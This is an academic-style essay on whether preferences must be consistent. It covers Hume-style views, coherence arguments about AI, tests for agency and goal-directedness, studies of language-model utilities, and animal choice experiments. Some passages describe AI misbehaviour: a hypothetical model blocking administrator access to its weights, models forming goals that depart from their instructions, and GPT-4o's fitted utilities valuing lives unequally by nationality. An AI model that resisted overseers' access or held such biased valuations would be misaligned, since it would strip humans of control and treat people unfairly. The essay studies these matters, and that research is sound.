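Broome argues against a view that goes back to David Hume, which holds that no preference is irrational by itself, however odd or self-destructive, and that we can criticise preferences only for depending on false beliefs or for being inconsistent with each other. Broome considers two ways to stop consistency from becoming empty. We could say that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about them justifies a preference. If we think fear of looking like a coward is a poor reason for a preference, the first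 rule makes both ways of staying at home the same outcome, and the second requires Maurice to value them equally, so his preferences form a cycle again under either rule.

Followers of Hume can't accept either rule, since both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Broome (1993) concludes in *Can a Humean be Moderate?* that they must either allow every pattern of preference among options that someone could actually face or give up Hume's view.

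Broome's rules are about what it is rational to care about, so they are of limited help to an observer who wants to know what Maurice does care about. If fear of looking like a coward keeps him from staying at home, it belongs in an account of his choices, whether or not it is a good reason. James Dreier's proposal, which is closer to what the observer needs, is to ask Maurice whether he cares about how an option relates to its alternative. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had but didn't mind, Dreier says his preferences are irrational after all. If he does care, he should be able to tell us how he ranks mountaineering against turning down Rome to stay at home. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative to staying at home. As with Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries over the weather, we would have to rely on what he tells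 us.

Mamou objects that Dreier's question can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she went to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she would be homesick. Nothing in this story suggests that she would prefer staying at home when she could have gone to Rome to mountaineering, so she fails the test. Yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about every comparison of this kind, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must settle so many choices they could never face before we accept their way of describing the ones they do face.

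Philip Pettit argues that people are moved by the properties of outcomes. Mamou illustrates this with John, who wants to go to the cinema but would disappoint his mother by going, so the same outing has an attractive property and an unattractive one. Decision theory starts from a given list of outcomes and puts no limits on what the list contains. Pettit therefore thinks it needs an outside rule for telling outcomes apart, and that the rule should come from folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Mamou agrees that something is missing but finds the appeal to folk psychology unsupported, and would prefer a separate theory of how agents represent their choices. On either proposal, an observer needs evidence about what an agent notices and cares about to tell whether the agent's choices are consistent.

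Redescribing outcomes can strip the independence axiom of content, just as it can transitivity. Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows people to give extra weight to the worst results of a gamble, which can violate independence. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that expected utility theory cannot capture such preferences, while Richard Pettigrew argues that it can. One could try to capture them by treating "nothing, after turning down a sure £50" as a worse outcome than plain nothing. If an observer allows this for every gamble, independence rules out as little as transitivity did for Maurice.

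### Counting what a ranking excludes

We can use counting to measure how much is lost. Suppose someone chooses once from every pair of options and is never indifferent. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each choice can go either way, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns. Only n! of these patterns come from a ranking, because there are n! ways to order the options.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that come from a ranking | Share |
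|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three stamps, only two of the eight patterns are cycles, one in each direction, and the stamp collector's is one of them. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would look consistent three times out of four. With ten stamps there are 45 pairs, and she would look consistent about once in ten million attempts. If a person's 45 choices all fit one ranking, that is therefore strong evidence that something systematic produced them.

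Specifying one of the 3,628,800 rankings also takes only about 22 bits, since 2²² is a little over 4 million, whereas an arbitrary pattern of choices takes 45, one for each pair. An observer who assumes the choices follow a ranking can always work it out by watching 22 well-chosen pairs, and can then predict the other 23 choices. Without that assumption, she could watch 44 choices and still have no basis for predicting the last.

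If "outcome" includes the menu, stamp A when the alternative was B is a different outcome from stamp A when the alternative was C. Each of the ten stamps becomes nine outcomes, one for each alternative, making 90 in all. Each outcome appears in exactly one pair, so no two choices can contradict each other. Every one of the 3.5 × 10¹³ patterns of choice therefore fits a ranking of the 90 outcomes, and in fact each fits about 4 × 10¹²⁴ different rankings. Nobody could ever offer 3,960 of the 4,005 possible comparisons among these outcomes, and Dreier's question would have to cover those 3,960.

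A smaller change does much less damage. Suppose the ten options are pieces of fruit, including a big apple and a small one, and the observer makes one exception for manners, letting the choice between the two apples go either way whatever the ranking implies. The number of patterns of choice that fit rises from 3,628,800 to 6,531,840, which is still about one in five million of the possible patterns. The observer can now explain Sen's guest and has given up less than one bit of information. She can still be wrong about the other 44 choices. The trouble with Maurice's defence is that it allows such exceptions wherever a cycle appears.

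### Utility over whole histories

The most detailed possible description of an outcome includes everything that ever happens, including everything the agent does. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses this description in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was responding to the argument that highly capable AI systems would avoid exploitable inconsistencies and so would look like expected utility maximisers, which would make them dangerous if their utility functions were even slightly wrong.

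Shah starts with an agent's entire policy, which gives its action a after any history h. He then defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function gives one point for each step at which the agent acts as its policy prescribes. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's own policy scores 1,000, and a policy that departs from it at even one step scores at most 999. So every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. This is the same construction as the forum wrapper, except that it assigns utilities to histories, so the objection that utilities belong to outcomes no longer applies.

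Shah asks whether this leaves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with any content. Without uncertainty, the axioms require only a transitive ordering of outcomes, and we can always produce one by ranking the history the agent brought about above the others it could have brought about. The independence and continuity axioms require more, but they concern lotteries, and nobody can offer an agent a lottery over whole histories because the offer, the agent's answer and the coin toss would all be part of the history.

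The theorem rules out more behaviour when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. It would then rule out the stamp collector's behaviour, since she pays 30 cents to return to the state she started in. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would depend only on the state of the world at one time, and says that such functions can't capture everything we care about. A person who keeps a promise, for example, may care about what she said last week as well as how things are now.

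Shah gives three examples of agents that maximise U without seeming to want anything: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. He sees no particular way to exploit any of them. The dealer could perhaps take money from an agent that happened to pay, but it's unclear what it would mean for the agent to have lost by its own standards. Shah concludes that we can't infer that something has goals just because it can be modelled as maximising expected utility.

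People who disagree with Shah about AI have mostly accepted this step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above all others. Its *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that the pressure towards coherence still matters. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds Shah broadly right, but treats the issue as more complicated than he allows. These pieces differ over which further facts about an agent would justify ascribing goals to it.

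Shah suggests looking at how the agent works. If an agent contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, he would usually expect it to pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. U is simple for the twitching robot, but for a randomly generated policy it would be as long as a list of what the agent does after every possible history.

### Short rules, short goals and the length of a wrapper

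A description is compact if it takes few bits in some fixed language. Either a behaviour or the preference behind it can have a compact description when the other does not.

A diner who always takes the dish on the left follows a rule that can be stated in a few words. Suppose a waiter shows her every pair from a set of ten dishes, tossing a coin each time to decide which dish goes on the left. An observer who records only which dishes were offered and chosen will see 45 random choices, which almost certainly don't fit any ranking. A utility function can fit them if it depends on the pair offered as well as the dish chosen, but describing it will take about 45 bits, one for each coin toss. With 100 dishes it would take about 4,950 bits, while the diner's rule would be no longer than before.

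The observer could shorten the description by including each dish's side of the table in the outcome and assigning 1 to whichever dish is on the left. This may be the right description if she likes things on the left, but if she just can't be bothered to choose, it attributes to her a taste she doesn't have. An observer who believes it might expect her to pay extra for the dish on the left.

In chess, by contrast, the goal is compact: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A table with the best move for every position would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries. A program that searched every possible continuation to the end of the game would also be compact, fitting on a page, but no computer could finish running it. Real players, human or machine, use procedures that are fast enough to run but sometimes choose the wrong move.

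Suppose a chess beginner wants to win, looks two moves ahead and counts the pieces. This short description of her goal and decision procedure predicts her moves, including her blunders. If we assume instead that she pursues some goal perfectly, it has to be a different goal. A utility function over final results would not fit her moves, because she would have to want to lose from some positions and win from others that are almost the same. We could assign utilities to individual positions and moves, but unless we used the rule that produced her moves, we would have to list those utilities one by one.

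With the rule, we can use the wrapper, which avoids the long list. If M is the shortest program for her play, the wrapped utility function U needs only M and the few extra lines that assign 1 to its output and 0 to every other legal move. We can also recover M's behaviour from U by trying each legal move and keeping the one that scores 1. Writing K for the length of the shortest description in our fixed language, we get

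K(U) ≤ K(M) + c and K(M) ≤ K(U) + d

where c and d are the lengths of the extra instructions and don't depend on the player. timtyler was therefore right that the wrapped function is hardly longer than the program. For a beginner at chess that may be quite short. For a whole person it would be as long as the shortest program that reproduces everything she would do, so Sotala's "insanely complex" is probably fair as well.

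The inequalities also mean that the wrapper can't save more than a fixed number of bits. A utility function over ordinary outcomes sometimes saves many, as when a 22-bit description replaces a 45-bit one. Some researchers use savings in description length to test whether something is an agent. But we can't tell from length alone how to divide a description into goal and procedure, and theorems show that degenerate explanations of an irrational agent can be about as short as sensible ones. The beginner's wrapped utility function contains her two-move search, her way of counting pieces and her wish to win. It predicts the same blunders as the ordinary description, but assigns each of them a utility of 1.

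## Do thermostats, robots and language models have preferences?

Any program can be described as maximising some utility function, so having a utility function doesn't distinguish a chess player from a stone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for the difference in how we predict things. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. We take the physical stance when we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

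We can use the intentional stance to predict even what a lectern will do, as Dennett noted. We could say that the lectern believes it is standing in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already expected that, so ascribing the belief and desire gains us nothing. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a person usually does help us predict what they will do. If we know that a commuter wants to catch the 8.15 and thinks it leaves from platform 2, we can predict where she will be at 8.14, which nobody could work out from the physics of her body.

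### The message-length test

One way to measure what we gain is to ask how long a message would have to be to describe what a system did. The sender can describe the behaviour directly. Or she can say what the system wants and how good it is at getting it, and then add whatever the receiver still can't work out. Ascribing the goal is justified if it makes the whole message shorter:

length(goal) + length(competence) + length(behaviour, given both) < length(best description without a goal)

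If the receiver assigns probability p to an event, telling her that it happened takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A goal that makes the behaviour more probable shortens the last part of the message.

A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "the coin always wants to land heads, and succeeds" is longer than "the coin always lands heads" and predicts nothing more. If someone claims that a hidden mind wanted the exact jumble of heads and tails produced by 30 tosses of an ordinary coin, stating what the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the results.

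A strong chess player passes easily. Suppose she has about 30 legal moves in each position. If the receiver knows nothing about her, sending each move takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the sender has explained that the player wants to win and always picks one of the three best moves, each takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Over 40 moves this saves about 130 bits, and the goal takes very few bits to state to someone who knows the rules. A receiver who can't find the best moves can still predict that the player will beat a weak opponent. The player will probably still win if the opponent tries a strange opening, although her moves will be different.

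The thermostat is a borderline case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" with the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". These are about equally long, which may be why Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. A falling stone is easier to classify. If we say it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the whole path. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. It plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

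The test depends on the observer as well as the system. Someone with a perfect model of the chess player's brain, and time to run it, could predict her moves without referring to her goal. The test also can't always separate her goal from her competence. If she makes an odd move, we can lower our estimate of her skill or give her a more complicated goal, and sometimes the two messages will be about equally long.

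### Machines that paint or shoot at blue things

Suppose two machines paint everything blue. We could say that each wants things to be blue, or wants them to look blue to people, or just runs a painting routine. If we then introduce a button that changes everyone's brain so that everything looks blue, one machine presses it and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting.

If the first machine keeps switching methods whenever we change its surroundings, and always picks whatever makes the most things look blue to people, we can reasonably say that this is its goal. The second machine is harder to interpret. Its goal may be for things to be blue regardless of how they look to people, or it may have no goal. We could give it a sprayer that works ten times as fast, or secretly fill its tins with red paint, and see whether it adjusts.

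The two machines behaved identically until the button appeared, so no description of their past behaviour could have told them apart. They differ in their policies. Suppose a machine has built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. It may want there to be a Sun with a shell around it, or it may want the Sun to have a shell if there is a Sun. Its policy seems to me to settle whether it would try to make a star in a place without one. Some people raise this as an objection to the view that we can choose whichever description is more convenient, since the Sun exists. A full policy may still fit more than one goal, though.

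Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans the scene and fires at anything that looks blue enough. After watching it for a day, we might conclude that it wants less blue in the world. Then it enters a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. It fires at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector.

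The program "if it looks blue, fire" correctly predicts what the robot does in every room, and it is shorter than either of two explanations based on preferences. The first is that the robot wants less blue but doesn't understand holograms. We would say this of a person who did the same, and it would lead us to expect the robot to learn, but the robot fires at the hologram on every visit. The second is that the robot has an unusual taste for shooting at holograms and sparing projectors. From the program, we can also predict that the robot would start shooting at yellow things if we fitted its camera with a lens that swapped blue and yellow.

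### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the message-length idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device responds to its inputs according to some fixed, possibly random, rule. An agent has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of one half, then updates on the behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

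Here M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and M_device is the same average for devices. Averaging automatically penalises complicated explanations, because a large set of possible rules spreads its probability over many behaviours.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which gives 24 contexts. An agent aimed to reach one of the balloons and took a wrong step with some unknown probability. The table gives the length of each description, which I have converted to bits.

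| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each extra bit halves the probability, so a lead of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that the comparison can allow for mistakes. The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed, yet the odds still favour an agent by about 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple device would rarely get there. The random walk fits both hypotheses badly. Sending 100 random moves in four directions takes 200 bits, and neither hypothesis gave a shorter description. The probability that the triangle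 was a device was 92%.

In another test the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. Describing this path took 133 bits if the triangle was treated as an agent with a single fixed goal, and 93 if it was treated as a device. When the observer allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description fell to 44 bits. This allowance is sensible, since people do change their minds, but the observer had to build it in. Without it, the triangle would have looked like a device.

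The observer also had to choose the 24 contexts and the four goals. One could try to avoid such choices by considering every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs contain an agent, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well. This creates the opposite problem that everything may start to look like an agent, because the penalty counts every step of a device's computation but none of an agent's planning. They therefore suggest handicapping agents, for example by doubling the penalty on the length of a utility function. That may be reasonable, but we can't learn from the system's behaviour that two is the right factor.

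### Would it act differently?

If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, "it wants to stop the water" fits its behaviour perfectly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) worry that a test based on compressing actual behaviour could therefore count the rock as an agent. They also point out that a single choice between two options is too short to compress. They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

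Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with a probability of 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. She can also put the cheese back and change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. Choosing left now usually takes it to the right, and a mouse that wants cheese should choose left again.

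The same method can separate what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values only as a means. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, then it cared about its position only because position affected the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that changes one part of the situation at a time, holds everything else fixed and records which choices change. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm correctly identifies every decision in the system and the goals those decisions serve.

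One of the assumptions is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, even after the experimenter's changes. A real mouse is unlikely to meet this standard, and a person even less so. The definition of an agent requires only adaptation, and the paper gives weaker conditions under which the algorithm will still find a decision, though it may also report some that aren't there. But if a mouse adapted to the cheese and never learned to handle the ice, the experimenter would still have to decide whether it is bad at moving on ice or prefers to slip.

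The answer for thermostats is more definite here than it was with message length. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is true of most reinforcement learning programs. After training, the policy is usually frozen and won't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. If so, when we say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, we are probably describing what its designers or owner wanted.

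The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness, which is why *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of it under the name "functional agency". Biehl and Virgo (2022) take a rival approach in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They ask whether a machine's internal states can be read consistently as beliefs about a decision problem in which the true state is hidden. It doesn't matter how the machine came about, so a thermostat would have to qualify without reference to its designers. The approach also allows a machine with no outputs to be consistently interpreted as influencing a hidden world, although it can't affect the real one.

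### How goal-directed is it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a goal helps us predict what a system does, rather than whether the system is an agent. It grew out of *Discovering Agents*, but criticises that paper for relying on a distinction between ordinary variables and the "mechanisms" that govern them. An observer can model the same mouse with or without the mechanisms, and the *Discovering Agents* algorithm finds an agent only if the model includes them.

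To measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, an observer picks a utility function and, for each level of success the system could achieve, finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies give her a range of predictions, from pursuing the goal badly to pursuing it perfectly, without assuming anything else about how the system works. She picks the prediction that best fits what the system did and scores how much better it does than guessing at random.

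Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction for a mouse that wants cheese is then that it will go towards it with a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to its actual move is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. Multiplying the utilities by 10 doesn't change the scores, which is correct because rescaling doesn't change a preference. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Anything that can't affect the cheese, such as a lectern, scores 0.

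An observer who doesn't know which utility function to test can search a whole class of them and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a simulated agent that crosses a 4 × 10 grid to reach a goal, while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero for every utility function they tried. They then used optimal agents and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the reward the agent was maximising fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier task gives less evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal. But the best score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

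This is a problem for using the measure to identify preferences. The agent was optimal for a reward that covered all four goal squares, but the best-scoring function left some of them out. An observer who believed that function might expect the agent to ignore a more distant goal square even when the nearest ones were blocked.

The measure also depends on which variables the observer looks at. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, just as every wrapped program maximises something. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring effects on the world. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little for the same reason. The scores apply only to the situations in which the observer measured them. Alexander's robot would score highly for removing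 blue until it met the hologram.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse scores 0, but 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so it can't show that a mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would probably agree, since they say that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that there is none. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from other mice. If there are two mice in the maze, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

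Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that systems don't store goals in any standard form. The experiment seems too narrow to support that conclusion. It used raw weights, whereas the work they criticise used a network's activity while it runs, and they admit that their choice of classifier may explain the result.

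They are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system. But once an observer has fixed the candidate goals, the variables and the environment, she can't also choose the score. For example, the triangle that ran in circles would have scored poorly as a balloon-seeker whatever she had hoped to find.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions and answer in a particular way. Unlike a thermostat, it can produce text that describes preferences as its own. But it learned to do so from text by people who have preferences, so it might produce fluent answers about preferences without having any.

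Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the answers fit together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent, much like a diner who always takes the dish on the left. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is

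P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The larger models' choices among lotteries also came closer to maximising expected utility. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, so the models could have failed the test, which makes the result far more informative than anything the wrapper can show. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. The utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

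Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give reasons to be careful with results like these. They found that small changes in how questions were presented could greatly change the results of surveys meant to establish which culture's values a model shares. A model's answers on one set of issues were also a poor guide to its answers on others. If a ranking of lives by nationality changes when the same question comes in a different format, it is hard to call it the model's preference. Counting the format as part of the outcome would restore consistency, but it would also make any other pattern of choices consistent.

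The two findings can both be true. A model's answers may form a consistent ordering under one wording and a different, equally consistent ordering under another. Averaging over the order of the options removes the effect of that order, but not other effects of presentation, such as wording. A forced choice also makes it hard to tell indifference from a slight preference. If a model is indifferent between two outcomes but reliably favours one phrase slightly, the fitted utilities will show a preference between the outcomes.

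Even if a language model gave the same answers however the questions were worded, those answers might not reflect its own preferences. The model could have learned how people generally rank outcomes, and could reproduce that ranking consistently without being disposed to bring any of the outcomes about. To find out whether it has such a disposition, we have to look at what it does when it can act.

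A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, they measured a model's abilities in controlled settings, worked out the best it could do with those abilities, and compared this with what it did. Most of the models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. This method allows for inability as an explanation of failure, whereas a revealed-preference account would have to treat the failure as a preference for doing worse.

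But the goals in these tests came from the instructions. The same model would have pursued other goals if instructed to, so the tests measure how hard a model works at an assignment. MacDermott and colleagues say that for systems of this kind, the observer should include the instruction among the utility function's variables. The simplest preference to ascribe may then be something like "follow the prompt", which would explain many different actions but would be little help in predicting what the model would do when the prompt leaves it a choice.

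Safety researchers worry about models pursuing goals that nobody assigned. Rajcic and Søgaard's example is a model that blocks administrator access to the server holding its weights. It might be protecting the weights, avoiding interference, or following a rule about server security learned from its training text. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests that we could test this by telling the model, truthfully, that administrators can no longer reach the weights through that server, and seeing whether it keeps blocking them. It should stop if it was protecting its weights, but carry on, like the machine that ignored the button, if it was following a security rule. The model's weights are normally frozen by this point, like a trained robot's policy, but unlike the thermostat, the model can take in new information about its situation from the prompt.

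This only works if the model believes what we tell it and doesn't treat the situation as a test. Some researchers instead read the reasoning that models write before they act, and have found models forming goals that depart from their instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard think that this relies too much on the reader's judgement and that it is unclear how often such behaviour would arise in ordinary use. They would rather watch many models interacting in realistic simulations, without starting from a list of possible goals. They accept that simulations will go out of date as people find new uses for the models. Researchers could also safely change what administrator access does in a simulation and see which models adapt.

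## Do animals have preferences that satisfy the axioms?

We can ask Maurice or a language model about choices that will never arise, but we can only observe what an animal does with the options in front of it, and it usually has to learn what those options are by trying them many times. Animals also rarely make the same choice every time, so experimenters tend to say that an animal prefers A to B if it takes A more than half the time. Transitivity then means that if an animal usually takes A over B and B over C, it also usually takes A over C. A stricter version requires it to take A over C at least as often as it takes A over B, and at least as often as it takes B over C.

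Completeness is hard to test by observing an animal's choices. An animal that can't compare two foods still has to eat one of them or go hungry, and if it takes each about half the time, it will look indifferent.

### Animals as shoppers

The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio began testing consumer theory on rats and pigeons in the 1970s. In one experiment, rats had a fixed number of lever presses to spend on root beer and Tom Collins mix. The experimenters then made the same amount of root beer take more presses, and gave the rats enough extra presses to get their old combination. The rats chose less root beer and more Collins mix. Choosing more root beer would have violated the weak axiom, because the rats could have had that combination before the change but chose the old one, which was still available. Pigeons in similar experiments also shifted towards whatever had become easier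 to get.

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*, measured preferences in much more detail, though in only two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey chose between two bundles of two drinks on a touchscreen, where bars showed the amount of each drink. The experimenters varied one amount until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. They repeated this to find hundreds of points of indifference and drew curves through them. One monkey gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice to get 0.1 ml of grape juice. The other wanted about 0.4 ml of water in return for the same amount of blackcurrant.

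The curves also predicted choices that the experimenters hadn't used to draw them. Across 228 new points of indifference, the average error was 0.02 ml for points on known curves and 0.04 ml for points on curves left out of the fitting. In the tests of transitivity, the monkeys went against the predicted ranking in at most 13% of trials on average, and usually far fewer. Their preferences also stayed consistent when the number of options changed.

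These are probably the most complete preferences anyone has measured in an animal, but they depend on the monkey's state. When the experimenters gave the monkeys 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before testing, the monkeys would give up much less blackcurrant juice for more grape juice, and their indifference curves changed shape.

Much simpler animals can pass a similar test. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* reports that the worm, which has only 302 neurons, satisfies GARP. According to the paper, most earlier work on animals didn't show this because biologists usually offered a choice between two items without varying the amounts, so they couldn't check whether the animal preferred more to less.

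Monkeys do less well on the independence axiom. *Risky choice* describes three rhesus monkeys that made thousands of choices between gambles. The experimenters changed both gambles in a pair in the same way, which should not change the preference between them if the axiom holds. The monkeys' preference reversed in only 8% of tests, but its strength changed substantially in 46%. A model in which an animal gives some probabilities too much or too little weight fitted their choices better than expected utility did. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, found that people and monkeys made comparable choices on tests of this axiom.

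### Cycles and decoys

In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive and consistent with a self-referent directional preference*, 40 female fish chose between males, two at a time, from sets of three. The choices of 36 females were transitive. As with the three stamps, random choices would be transitive three times out of four, so we would expect about 30 by chance. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), but it is only modest evidence that the fish rank males.

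The evidence for cycles can also be weak. In Sharoni Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), 15 bees chose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. Shafir took this as evidence that bees compare flowers one feature at a time rather than giving each flower a fixed value. The other 12 bees' choices were consistent with either account.

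A study of gray jays gave a clearer result. Twelve semi-tame birds in Algonquin Park, Ontario, hopped into wire tubes to collect raisins, which they hid in nearby trees. Raisins further inside a tube were presumably more dangerous to fetch. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of tubes.

| Nearer raisins | Further raisins | Average share choosing the nearer | Range across the 12 jays |
|---|---|---|---|
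| 1 at 28 cm | 2 at 42 cm | 71% | 56–86% |
| 2 at 42 cm | 3 at 56 cm | 82% | 72–100% |
| 1 at 28 cm | 3 at 56 cm | 48% | 32–60% |

Every jay took the nearer raisins more often than not in the first two tests, so transitivity requires them to prefer one raisin at 28 cm to three at 56 cm. No jay significantly preferred the one raisin. Most seem to have been roughly indifferent, so transitivity fails without a definite cycle. The jays could have been following a simple rule of staying near the entrance unless going further got them a lot more food, which might mean two extra raisins but not one.

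The worm *C. elegans* can have cyclic preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Pooling data from many animals can create a cycle even if every individual is consistent. If a third of the worms rank the odours A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, two thirds will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The experimenters ruled out this explanation and traced the cycle to the worm's sensory neurons, where one odour can alter the response to another. The same species therefore appears to choose consistently among bacterial foods but, like the stamp collector, in a cycle among these three odours.

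Other experiments add a decoy, a third option that is worse than the two under study. If each option has a fixed value, the decoy shouldn't change how often an animal chooses one of the original options relative to the other. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people often violate it. It is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.

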